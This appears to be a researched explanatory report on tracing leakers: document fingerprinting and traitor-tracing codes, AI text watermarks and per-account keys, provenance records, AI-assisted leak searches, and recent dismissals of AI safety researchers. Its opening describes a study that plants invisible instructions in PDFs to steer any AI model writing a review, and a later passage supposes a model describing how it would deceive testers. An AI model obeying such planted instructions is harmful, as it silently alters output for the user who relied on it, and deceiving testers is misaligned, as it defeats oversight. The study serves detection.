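Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SemTrace*, found a way to influence which facts an AI model includes in a summary. They wanted to catch academics who let a model write their peer reviews. For each research paper, they selected twelve pairs of true facts that reviews seldom mention. They put invisible text in the PDF instructing any model that read it to include one fact from each pair in its review. Another model then checked which of the facts the review contained.

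Reviews of the marked papers contained recognisable evidence for about 11 of the 12 choices, while reviews of unmarked papers contained evidence for fewer than two. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the method caught all the reviews of marked papers from one conference and 98 percent from another. After a model neutrally paraphrased the reviews, the method still caught 68 and 92 percent. The researchers chose the threshold on the same reviews they used to measure success, so false alarms could be more common in practice. They also gave each fact a fixed place in the review, which made it easier to find.

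The experiment tested only whether a review came from one known copy and did not try to tell thousands of recipients apart. Zhang and colleagues always used codes with six 0s and six 1s. There are only 924 of these, too few to give each of 4,000 staff a different one. The method also fails if the model ignores the hidden instruction or never receives it. Even so, a journalist who uploads a leaked PDF to an AI model and publishes the summary could pass on a mark that neither the journalist nor the source ever saw.

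The table compares the marks. Few of the experiments tested photographs or retyping directly, so the entries for these are mostly inferences from how the marks work.

| Mark | Text copied and pasted | Photograph | Retyped word for word | Summary in new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Usually lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Printer dots | Lost | May survive in a sharp colour image | Lost | Lost |
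| Look-alike spaces and letters, zero-width characters | Survive unless software cleans the text | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Mark in a page image | Lost | Uncertain; rotation and cropping can defeat it | Lost | Lost |
| Variations in wording | Survive | Survive | Survive | Mostly lost |
| Hidden instruction to an AI model | Survives if the copy includes the hidden text | Lost | Lost | Can influence a summary that a model writes from the file |

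### When two recipients compare copies

Two employees who compare their copies of the twelve-variation memo will find about six differences. By choosing either wording at each of the six, they can produce 64 versions, including their own two. Nearly all of the other 62 match colleagues' copies, because the company has used almost every combination. If the pair leak one of those, they can frame a colleague, deliberately or by accident.

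The two people cannot find or change the marks in the other six places, because their copies agree there. Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, call this the marking assumption, meaning that people who compare copies can detect and alter only the marks that differ between them. The six unchanged places still narrow the search to about 62 people, including the pair.

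Mathematicians have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to stop piracy. Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in the 1990s to find out which customers had supplied the secret keys inside illegal decoders. Dan Boneh and James Shaw then studied digital works in which each copy carries its own mark, or fingerprint. They proposed frameproof codes, which prevent any group up to a chosen size from assembling the fingerprint of somebody outside the group, as *Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (2023) explains. These codes protect innocent people from being framed, but a company also needs a tracing method to identify the guilty, as *PSUM* (2017) notes.

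In an example of Boneh and Shaw's code for three people, *Robust Fingerprint of Location Trajectories Under Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the second person the code 000-111-111. The first person's code is 111-111-111 and the third's is 000-000-111. The company shuffles the nine digits into a secret order before placing them in the document. If the first and third people compare copies, they find six differences, but they cannot tell which belong to the first block and which to the second. To frame the second person, they would have to set the right three of those six digits to 1 and the other three to 0, and a random choice of three succeeds one time in 20.

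Longer blocks make this harder. With ten digits per block, a random choice of ten succeeds one time in 184,756. But the code needs one block per person, so a staff of 4,000 would require 40,000 digits.

### Tardos's codes

In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, Tardos (2003) found much shorter codes by using more randomness. For each place in the document, the company secretly picks the probability of a 1, usually very low or very high. It then draws each person's digit at random with that probability.

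When a copy leaks, the company scores each recipient by how well their copy matches it, giving rare matches more weight. Suppose each copy had a one-in-ten chance of getting a 1 at some place, and the leaked copy has a 1 there. In the scoring that Laarhoven and de Weger describe, everyone whose copy has a 1 there gains three points, and everyone else loses a third of a point. An innocent person's expected score is zero (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓). People who helped make the leaked copy tend to accumulate points, and the company accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

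Tardos's original code needs about 100 × c² × ln(1/ε) two-way choices, where c is the largest number of people who might compare copies, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing a particular innocent person, and ln is the natural logarithm. For two people and a chance of one in a million, that is 100 × 4 × 13.816, or about 5,526 choices.

If each innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of being accused, the chance that at least one innocent person among 4,000 staff is accused can be up to 0.4 percent. To reduce that overall chance to one in a million, the company would need about 8,844 choices.

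Later work reduced the 100. Blayer and Tassa proved that 85 is enough. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues calculated that a code about a fifth as long as the original would achieve typical error rates, under some reasonable statistical assumptions. Laarhoven and de Weger proved that 23.79 is enough for any group of two or more, if the company accepts a chance of at least ε that it identifies no one in the group. For the pair in the example, this reduces the length to about 1,315. Their lower figure of 4.93 applies only to very large groups.

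### Why a short memo cannot carry such a code

Xu and colleagues fitted about one two-way choice into every 23 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. At that rate, a 500-word memo has roughly 670 tokens, enough for about 29 choices. A code of 1,315 choices would need around 30,000 tokens, or about 23,000 words. Better mathematics can shorten the code only so far, because Tardos also proved that his codes are within a constant factor of the shortest possible.

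Invisible characters can fit a code into far less text. Raz and colleagues report that zero-width characters can store about two bits per visible character. At that density, a 500-word memo could hold around 6,000 bits, which is enough for the original Tardos code, but retyping the memo removes the code.

The marking assumption also fits text badly, because a source can reword any sentence without knowing whether it contains a mark. A pirate can't alter a film that freely, since it has to stay intact to sell. Some codes tolerate a limited share of altered marks, according to *PSUM*, but a thorough paraphrase may exceed that limit.

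Oda's results look better than this arithmetic suggests, mostly because the standard of proof is lower. When two simulated recipients mixed their versions choice by choice, the best match was one of the two in 96.8 percent of trials with only 40 choices visible, and in every trial with 100. With 40 choices, then, about one accusation in 31 would fall on an innocent person, even in a pool of only 50. Tardos's formula is meant for cases where that risk must be about one in a million. An error rate of 3.2 percent may be good enough for deciding whom to interview first, but it is a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

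### From experiments to workplaces

None of the recent experiments involved a leak from an employer. Oda, who co-invented the patented system that the work builds on, wrote about companies that sell data. Raz and colleagues were trying to stop malicious software and careless uploads, and Zhang and colleagues were studying peer review. The results show that the techniques can work under the conditions the researchers chose, but not that any employer uses them.

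EFF says some printer makers acknowledge that their machines add tracking codes, but few give details, and most of those that TU Dresden asked declined to comment. A company selling software to mark staff documents may say that its marks survive photographs or rewording. To judge that claim, a buyer or a court would need to know how many recipients the test included, how much of the document leaked, and how often the software named the wrong person. For example, "99 percent accurate" could mean that the software read 99 percent of the digits in the marks correctly or that it found the right person 99 percent of the time.

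Public evidence from workplaces is even scarcer. Neither the Winner case nor the Tesla case establishes that a hidden mark identified anyone. An employer may also keep quiet about a trap that worked so it can use it again.

Even if a leaked document perfectly matches one recipient's copy, that recipient may not have leaked it. The employer made every version, so it could have leaked that copy itself, or somebody with access to its files could have done so. In Oda's system, each recipient signs a digital summary of their copy on delivery, which stops the employer from assigning a different copy to a suspect afterwards. Oda argues that this prevents false accusations, but the signature proves only that the suspect received the copy.

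## Can a watermark in AI output identify the person who generated it?

Several large AI developers now put a hidden watermark in the text their models write, mainly because EU law has required it since August 2026. This matters to an insider who discloses a model's output as evidence, or who uses a model to draft or translate a report. The watermarks that Anthropic and OpenAI describe show which company's model probably produced a text and contain no information about the user. But a provider could build a watermark that identifies the user, and it may not need one if it has stored the conversation.

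### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one partly at random. A watermark influences that pick. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a simple way to do this:

1. Before each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding text into a random number generator.
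2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list of favoured tokens and a "red" list of all the others.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often where several words would do. Where only one word fits, the change makes little difference.
4. A detector with the same key later rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

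Detectors of this kind, including the one in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), turn the count into a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical random variation in the number of green tokens.

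Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a typical variation of √50, or about 7.07. If the detector counts 140, z is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7. About 8 in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. The 2023 paper uses a threshold of 4 as an example, which gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts.

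Shorter passages give much weaker evidence of a watermark. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same 70 percent, but z is only 1.8, and about one in 17 unmarked passages of that length would have at least as many green tokens.

Newer watermarks avoid favouring particular words overall. A co-inventor of OpenAI's textGrain watermark gives a simplified example in a Chinese news article, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan, 2026). Without the watermark, a model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally common, but a detector can use the key to determine which word was made more likely.

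### Who uses watermarks, and how often detectors find them

Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that Google uses in its Gemini models. Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way yet to limit the watermark to one region. According to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026), OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text by default in the EU, while business customers anywhere can switch the watermark on for their own products.

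OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 percent of 400-token passages, at a setting meant to flag 1 percent of unmarked text. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less choice of words. Editing also weakens the signal. Fan reports that replacing 10 percent of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cut detection from 92 to 66 percent, and replacing 25 percent cut it to 17 percent.

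Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) reports that the company's method detected 91 to 95 percent of 256-token watermarked texts, at a stricter setting meant to flag only 0.1 percent of unmarked text. Mistral found that its method outperformed SynthID-Text and textGrain, and OpenAI found that textGrain did at least as well as the alternatives it tested. Each company ran its own comparison, so the rankings deserve less weight than the general pattern that a watermark is easy to detect in long, unedited prose but usually not in a couple of sentences quoted in a newspaper.

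### One shared key or a key for each account

A z-score of 5.7 is strong evidence that a text came from a system using a particular key. If all users share that key, the score provides no evidence about which of them generated the text. Anthropic says that neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that could reveal a user, organisation or chat. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector shows only whether it found an OpenAI watermark.

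The same kind of watermark can identify an account if the provider gives each account its own key. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas tested this in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) with nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, none of which encoded an identity. They ran the detector with every account's key and chose the account with the highest score if that score passed a threshold. With 16 accounts, every method identified the right account at least 96 percent of the time.

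A large provider would have to search far more than 16 keys, so a false match would be more likely. In the experiment, each wrong key had a 1 percent chance of passing the threshold. With 4,000 accounts, about 40 wrong keys would pass, although choosing the highest score would eliminate many of them. A long text gives better results. By the formula, a search through a million wrong keys has less than a 1 percent chance of finding one that scores 5.7 or more, but a search through a billion would find about eight.

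Someone without the keys may also be able to link texts to an account. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from known accounts, marked with one of the text watermarks. With 4,000 texts from each of 16 accounts, it identified the account behind a new text 73 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. With only 100 texts per account, it was right 11 percent of the time. When all accounts shared a key, the classifier did no better than chance.

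A user's exposure depends largely on how the company assigns its keys, which outsiders cannot easily check. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark using only prompts and responses. Ten versions of a published test found nothing, even though Anthropic had said the model was marked. A redesigned test found a suggestive pattern, but the model had refused 44 percent of the requests and its refusals were uneven, so the result was inconclusive by the study's own rules.

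If outsiders struggle to establish that a watermark exists, they will find it even harder to confirm that everyone shares the same key. They could send the same prompts from several accounts and train a classifier like Aremu's to tell the responses apart. Success would suggest that the accounts have separate keys, but failure would be only weak evidence that they share one, because the researchers demonstrated the method on only one text watermark.

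A watermarking system can use different keys without assigning them to different users. Mistral picks a set of keys at random for each request to keep responses varied. If a company recorded which set it used each time, a match could narrow the search. But with 64 sets, the most in Mistral's main comparison, about one request in 64 would still fit.

### A user number hidden in the text

A provider can also encode a number in the text, such as an account or session number. Researchers call this a multi-bit watermark because the hidden message consists of several bits (binary digits). *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can carry a user ID, the time and the model's ID.

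*SAEMark* (2025) summarises one design that divides the user's number into segments. For each token, the software picks a segment, and the value of that segment helps determine which tokens are green. To read the number, a detector tries the possible values of each segment and keeps the one that gives the highest count of green tokens in the text. A 32-bit number can distinguish about 4.3 billion accounts.

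A 32-bit message is hard to recover from a 200-token text because each bit has only about six tokens of evidence. Recent methods do this much more reliably than earlier ones. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered the whole message from 89.8 percent of such texts, compared with 20.8 percent for an older method. With a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 accounts, it still succeeded 86 percent of the time after 10 percent of the tokens were replaced.

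Thorough rewording is harder for a watermark to survive. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90 percent accuracy in recovering 32 bits from a 300-token text after paraphrasing. If that means 90 percent of the individual bits, and the errors are independent, the detector would read the full 32-bit number correctly only about 3 percent of the time. Error-correcting codes could improve on this, but they take up space in the text.

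These are research results, and as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them, their own watermarks don't contain a user number. Even a correctly decoded number identifies an account, not a person. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) lists investigating leaked text as one use of such marks, but advises against treating a mark as the only evidence when the stakes are high.

### Matching the text with a stored conversation

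A provider that keeps its users' conversations can search them for a disclosed passage. *CertMark* (2026) cites *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, in which "retrieval" means looking up a text among a provider's stored outputs.

Such a search can work with a short quotation. Suppose a 60-token passage contains 30 places where the model had two equally likely options. If another user sent the same prompt, the chance of getting an identical passage would be about one in a billion (1 in 2³⁰). A stock phrase or a standard piece of code involves fewer choices and might appear in thousands of conversations. Rewording the passage would defeat a search for exact matches, but the provider could also search for passages with a similar meaning.

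A provider may learn much more from a match in its stored conversations than from a watermark, since a conversation can include the account, the time and everything the user typed. But the search will find nothing if the provider has deleted its copy or the user ran the model on another organisation's computers. A watermark stays with the text. Aremu and colleagues point out that an authority with the detector and a list of each account's key could keep tracing new texts without seeing the provider's logs.

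A watermark can also help identify a writer when combined with stored conversations. Suppose an anonymous letter to a regulator contains Claude's watermark. Anthropic says light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's own words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation carries it throughout. The watermark would not identify the writer, but it would suggest searching Anthropic's conversation records. Most employers would have to ask Anthropic for those records, but an AI developer whose employee used the developer's own model may already have the watermark key, the detector and the conversation.

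### Signed records in images and other files

Files can also carry a signed provenance record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies call the records Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits a file lists facts such as what created the file and what changes were made. It adds a short digital summary of the file's contents and signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

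The information a record reveals about a person depends on the software that creates it. Camera makers and photo editors use the same standard, so a record may contain a device model, a time or a photographer's name. Anthropic says its records show only that Claude made or processed the file. The signature identifies the company that signed, not the person using its software. Even without a name, an exact creation time could lead an investigator to one entry in a company's logs.

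Like other metadata, the record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Supporting EU trustworthy AI ecosystem* lists uploads, resizing, file format changes and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI therefore also puts a SynthID watermark in its images. The watermark may survive even when a screenshot removes the record.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the EU market by then, an amending regulation gave providers until 2 December to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

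On 10 June, the European Commission announced the final version of a voluntary code of practice on how providers can comply with Article 50(2) (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all agreed to it, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, which also notes an exception for very short text. Article 50(2) requires providers to show that content is artificial, so a provider can use one shared key and leave out any information about the user.

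California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) differs on both points. It requires marks only in images, video and audio, not in text, but the mark must contain a unique identifier. The Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853* postponed their compliance date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. It also requires large online platforms to detect standard provenance data from January 2027. Makers of cameras and recorders must offer users a hidden mark on new devices from January 2028.

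According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the Act requires the hidden mark to give the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, where feasible and reasonable. Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a file. The tool must not reveal "personal provenance data", which the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines as provenance data containing personal information, or unique device, system or service information that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. Providers also may not retain any such data found in files that people submit to the tool.

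These limits protect users from other people who run the tool, but much less from the provider. The identifier can be a meaningless string of digits to everyone else while the provider keeps a table linking it to an account. The rules for the tool do not prohibit such a table, so an AI company could follow them and still trace an image to an employee.

SB 1000, a California bill introduced in 2026, would remove the term "personal provenance data" from the Act, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

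### Using a watermark to prove that an output is real

Suppose an employee gives a journalist a transcript in which a model describes how it would deceive its testers, and the company calls the transcript a fake. A watermark could show that the company's model probably wrote the text.

OpenAI's figures give a sense of how strong that evidence is. The journalist might have 400 tokens of unedited prose and initially think it equally likely that an OpenAI model or a human wrote it. If the detector catches 95 percent of watermarked text and wrongly flags 1 percent of other text, finding the watermark raises the probability that the model wrote the prose to about 99 percent, while finding none lowers it to about 5 percent. If somebody has replaced a quarter of the words, the detector catches only 17 percent of watermarked text, and finding no watermark lowers the probability only to about 46 percent.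 So the absence of a watermark does not show that an edited transcript is fake.

Finding a watermark doesn't show that a transcript is an honest account of a test. A hoaxer could ask ChatGPT to write a sinister confession, which would carry a genuine watermark. The watermark doesn't record the prompt, the date or whether the user asked for fiction. Forgers may not need the model to write the text. Aremu and colleagues note that researchers have shown that people can learn a watermark's rules from many outputs and imitate them.

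Checking the watermark usually requires the company's help. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers can apply to use its detector. OpenAI gives approved researchers and expert organisations access to its own. A journalist who submits a leaked transcript may alert the company to the leak, much as The Intercept alerted the NSA by sending it the pages Winner had leaked. A journalist who was refused access would be unable to check the watermark.

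Signed records avoid this problem because any software that supports C2PA can read them without the company's permission, but the journalist needs the original file. The stored conversation, which includes the prompts and the date, is often the best evidence of what happened in a test. A regulator or court may be able to demand it from the company, but it may also show which employee ran the test.

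## How do AI companies look for the source of a disclosure?

When confidential information appears in the press, a company can work back from the article to the employees who knew the information. The NSA did something similar in Winner's case, but it had a copy of the leaked report. An employer with a language model may need only the article, and can run the search after every unwelcome story.

### OpenAI's internal search tool

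OpenAI reportedly looks for sources with a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and e-mails. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* summarises a February 2026 report on the tool by the news site The Information. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which looks for files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

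The report relies on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. Such a tool is technically plausible, though. OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal agent that answers plain-language questions about company data and can draw on Slack messages and Google Docs. The Decoder speculates that this agent could also search for leaks.

A language model can match meaning as well as exact words, so it could find the file behind a news story even if the journalist paraphrased everything. It could also identify people who only heard the information secondhand. If someone hears about a failed safety test over lunch and later mentions it to a friend on Slack, the software can add both to the list of people who knew.

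A list of everyone with permission to read a document may include hundreds of people who have never heard of it. The access log gives a shorter list, of the people who opened it.

### Intersecting access lists

A list of everyone with access to a single fact may be too long to be useful, but an article usually contains several facts. Suppose an article about a company with 4,000 staff reveals three facts, each from a different file. The company's records show that 400 people can open the first file, 300 the second and 200 the third. If one person took all three facts from these files, that person must be on all three lists.

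If the three lists were independent, only about 1.5 people would be on all of them by chance (4,000 × 0.1 × 0.075 × 0.05). Real lists overlap much more because companies usually grant access by team. Suppose the same 100 safety staff can open all three files. The remaining 300, 200 and 100 places on the lists go to the other 3,900 employees, and fewer than one of them would be expected on all three by chance. The anonymity set is then about 100 people, nearly all of them in the safety team, which investigators would probably have suspected anyway from the subject of the article.

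The access log can narrow the search further. If 20 of the 100 people opened the first file, 12 of those also opened the second, and 6 of those also opened the third, the anonymity set falls to 6.

A source who speaks to the press more than once becomes easier to find. If each of three articles could have come from only a tenth of the staff, and the three groups are unrelated, the number of suspects falls from 4,000 to 400, then 40, then 4. The FBI made this kind of comparison when it checked Albury's records against 27 published documents.

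The method assumes that one person supplied everything, but journalists often have several sources. Suppose Ana, who can open only the first file, gives a reporter one fact, and Ben, who can open only the second, gives another. If Carol, who has spoken to nobody, is the only employee who can open both files, the intersection rules out Ana and Ben and leaves only Carol.

### Why an accurate test can accuse many innocent people

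Investigators may also use a test that flags employees as suspicious based on their messages, downloads or writing style. Suppose the test always flags the source and wrongly flags only 1 percent of innocent people. If the company runs it on all 4,000 staff, it will flag the source and about 40 innocent people, so someone who is flagged has only about a 1 in 41 chance of being the source.

The same test is much more useful on a small group, as the table shows. It assumes that the group includes the source.

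| People tested | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Average number of innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 staff | 1% | 40 | 2.4% |
| All 4,000 staff | 0.1% | 4 | 20% |
| 100 people with access to the files | 1% | 1 | 50% |
| 6 people who opened the files | 1% | 0.05 | 95% |

The assumption that the source is in the group matters most for the group of six. If the information came from a contractor or an investor, all six are innocent, but there is still about a 6 percent chance that the test flags at least one of them. If it did, an investigator who made that assumption would be almost certain that an innocent person was guilty.

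A second test helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If an independent test also wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people, it would flag an average of 0.4 of the 40 innocent people flagged by the first. But if both tests react to much the same behaviour, the second might flag half of the 40 again, leaving 20 innocent people under suspicion along with the source.

The error rate can also vary between departments. Software could treat frequent contact with outside safety organisations as a warning sign because it might be unusual across the whole company, even though it is part of the job for some safety researchers.

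### Identification by writing style

If the source wrote an anonymous letter to the board or a regulator, investigators can compare its style with each employee's writing. This technique, called stylometry, relies largely on habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "of" or "however", how long their sentences are and where they put commas. Investigators measure these features in the letter and in samples of each suspect's writing, then rank the suspects by similarity. An employer may have years of e-mails to use as samples. The technique is much less useful on a newspaper article, because the journalist chose most of the words.

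A ranking of suspects by writing style always puts somebody first, even if the real author is not among them. People also write differently in a quick chat message than in a formal complaint, and colleagues pick up phrases from each other. Any of these could make an innocent employee the closest match.

Language models can use both writing style and clues in the content to identify a writer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used them to link online accounts belonging to the same person. The models extracted identifying details from each person's posts, searched for accounts with similar details, and compared the best candidates more closely. In the most successful test, they found 68 percent of the true matches, and 90 percent of the matches they reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that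 level of accuracy.

A company could not expect the same results from a one-page letter. The experiment used people's posting histories, which can reveal their work and interests, so its results do not measure how well a model can identify someone from style alone. Those details would also be less useful for telling apart members of one safety team, who share much of that background. Even with this information, one in ten reported matches was wrong.

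### The 2024 dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, The Information reported, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. It was not clear what either was alleged to have leaked.

The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that the case might have concerned Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning. The only grounds were that Q* had been the company's one major recent leak and that the two men's work fitted the subject, as many of their colleagues' work would have.

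Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive detail, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #8* that if this account was true, the investigation looked like a "highly unsuccessful fishing expedition", meaning a search for any offence the company could find.

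Mowshowitz also found it suspicious that Aschenbrenner had not signed an employee letter calling on OpenAI's board to resign, and that many others who did not sign had left within six months. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because people who disagreed with most of their colleagues had their own reasons to leave. Aschenbrenner's account of the document matters more, because a very similar dispute arose two years later.

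### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, Korbak as the company's technical contact for METR. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

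The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed researchers over an alleged leak, at first without naming them. It later named them, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The researchers say they did not tell the press about the dismissals. If so, someone else leaked the news.

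Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, citing how they handled information, and that Korbak and Balesni had dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work. They disagree about whether any of the three broke a rule and whether OpenAI's stated reason was the real one.

OpenAI first told the Journal that the three researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation". Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch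 asked which policies the researchers had broken. The company's statements are consistent with each other, but not detailed enough for an outsider to check.

The researchers replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published it on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different reason for dismissal.

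Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. OpenAI calls the policies "clear". Dated copies of the rules and of Korbak's messages to METR would largely settle who is right.

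Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which includes ensuring that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. He said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with board members and senior executives. He therefore accepts that he gave materials to outsiders, as Aschenbrenner did. The remaining dispute is over whether those materials were still confidential and whether he had permission to share them.

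Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's e-mail. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. The executive's e-mails appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access. Her account should be fairly easy to check, because the company's systems would probably have records of her requests to IT, when she opened the e-mail, and any written message to the executive.

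The letter also responds to two rumours. The researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to negotiate limits on such designs with other companies. This is only modest evidence, since another safety researcher might have wanted to expose the designs to get them limited. The other rumour concerned a memo written for the board. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

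The three believe that OpenAI used the alleged breaches as a pretext. They claim the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, NPR reports. All three had posted about safety or slowing down AI development in September. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on slowing development, according to the letter, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all, so the posts alone do not explain why it chose these three. Their contact with outsiders is a more plausible explanation, and OpenAI's statements suggest it was part of the reason. The main dispute is whether that contact was misconduct or ordinary safety work.

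OpenAI denies retaliating. In an internal memo the company gave to the press, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included placing outside auditors within OpenAI and stating clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### The phones and the Signal chats

A second Wall Street Journal report added details of the investigation. Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026) dates the report to Thursday 22 October. The next day, the Hindustan Times published an article with the same headline as the Journal's, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026).

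According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Emarat Al Youm reports that only some of the three had used the setting. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of giving an outside expert information about its model designs. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Their letter, written two weeks before the second Journal report, does not mention Signal or their phones.

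Signal is a messaging app that encrypts conversations so that its operator and the phone network cannot read them. Anyone who can look at the unlocked phone can read the chat. If disappearing messages are turned on, the app deletes each message from both phones after a set time, but an investigator with the unlocked phone can still see who the contact was and that the setting is on. Whether an employer may lawfully inspect a personal phone is a separate question.

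The setting is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use it for ordinary privacy. In an invented example, 90 percent of people who leak over Signal turn it on, as do 45 percent of safety researchers who use the app but don't leak. Finding the setting turned on would then double the odds that someone is a source, raising a 10 percent chance based on other evidence to about 18 percent.

The company also cannot use the missing messages to prove that a researcher passed on a model design, and a researcher whose chats were harmless has lost the best defence. In the Vardy case, the judge held missing messages against the two women after finding that they had destroyed the messages deliberately. Turning on a common privacy setting before any investigation begins is much less suspicious.

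Contact with Redwood was not suspicious by itself either. NPR notes that OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and Redwood to examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach. But that permission may not have covered the designs of new models, so a chat with a Redwood researcher could still have broken the rules. The contents of the chats would show whether it did, if anyone still has them.

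The dismissals came before the arrest of the OpenAI employee accused of bugging a conference room, and the cases are separate, although Free Press Journal links them and says the dismissals came after the arrest. OpenAI did have security problems, and some employees had raised concerns about its practices even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

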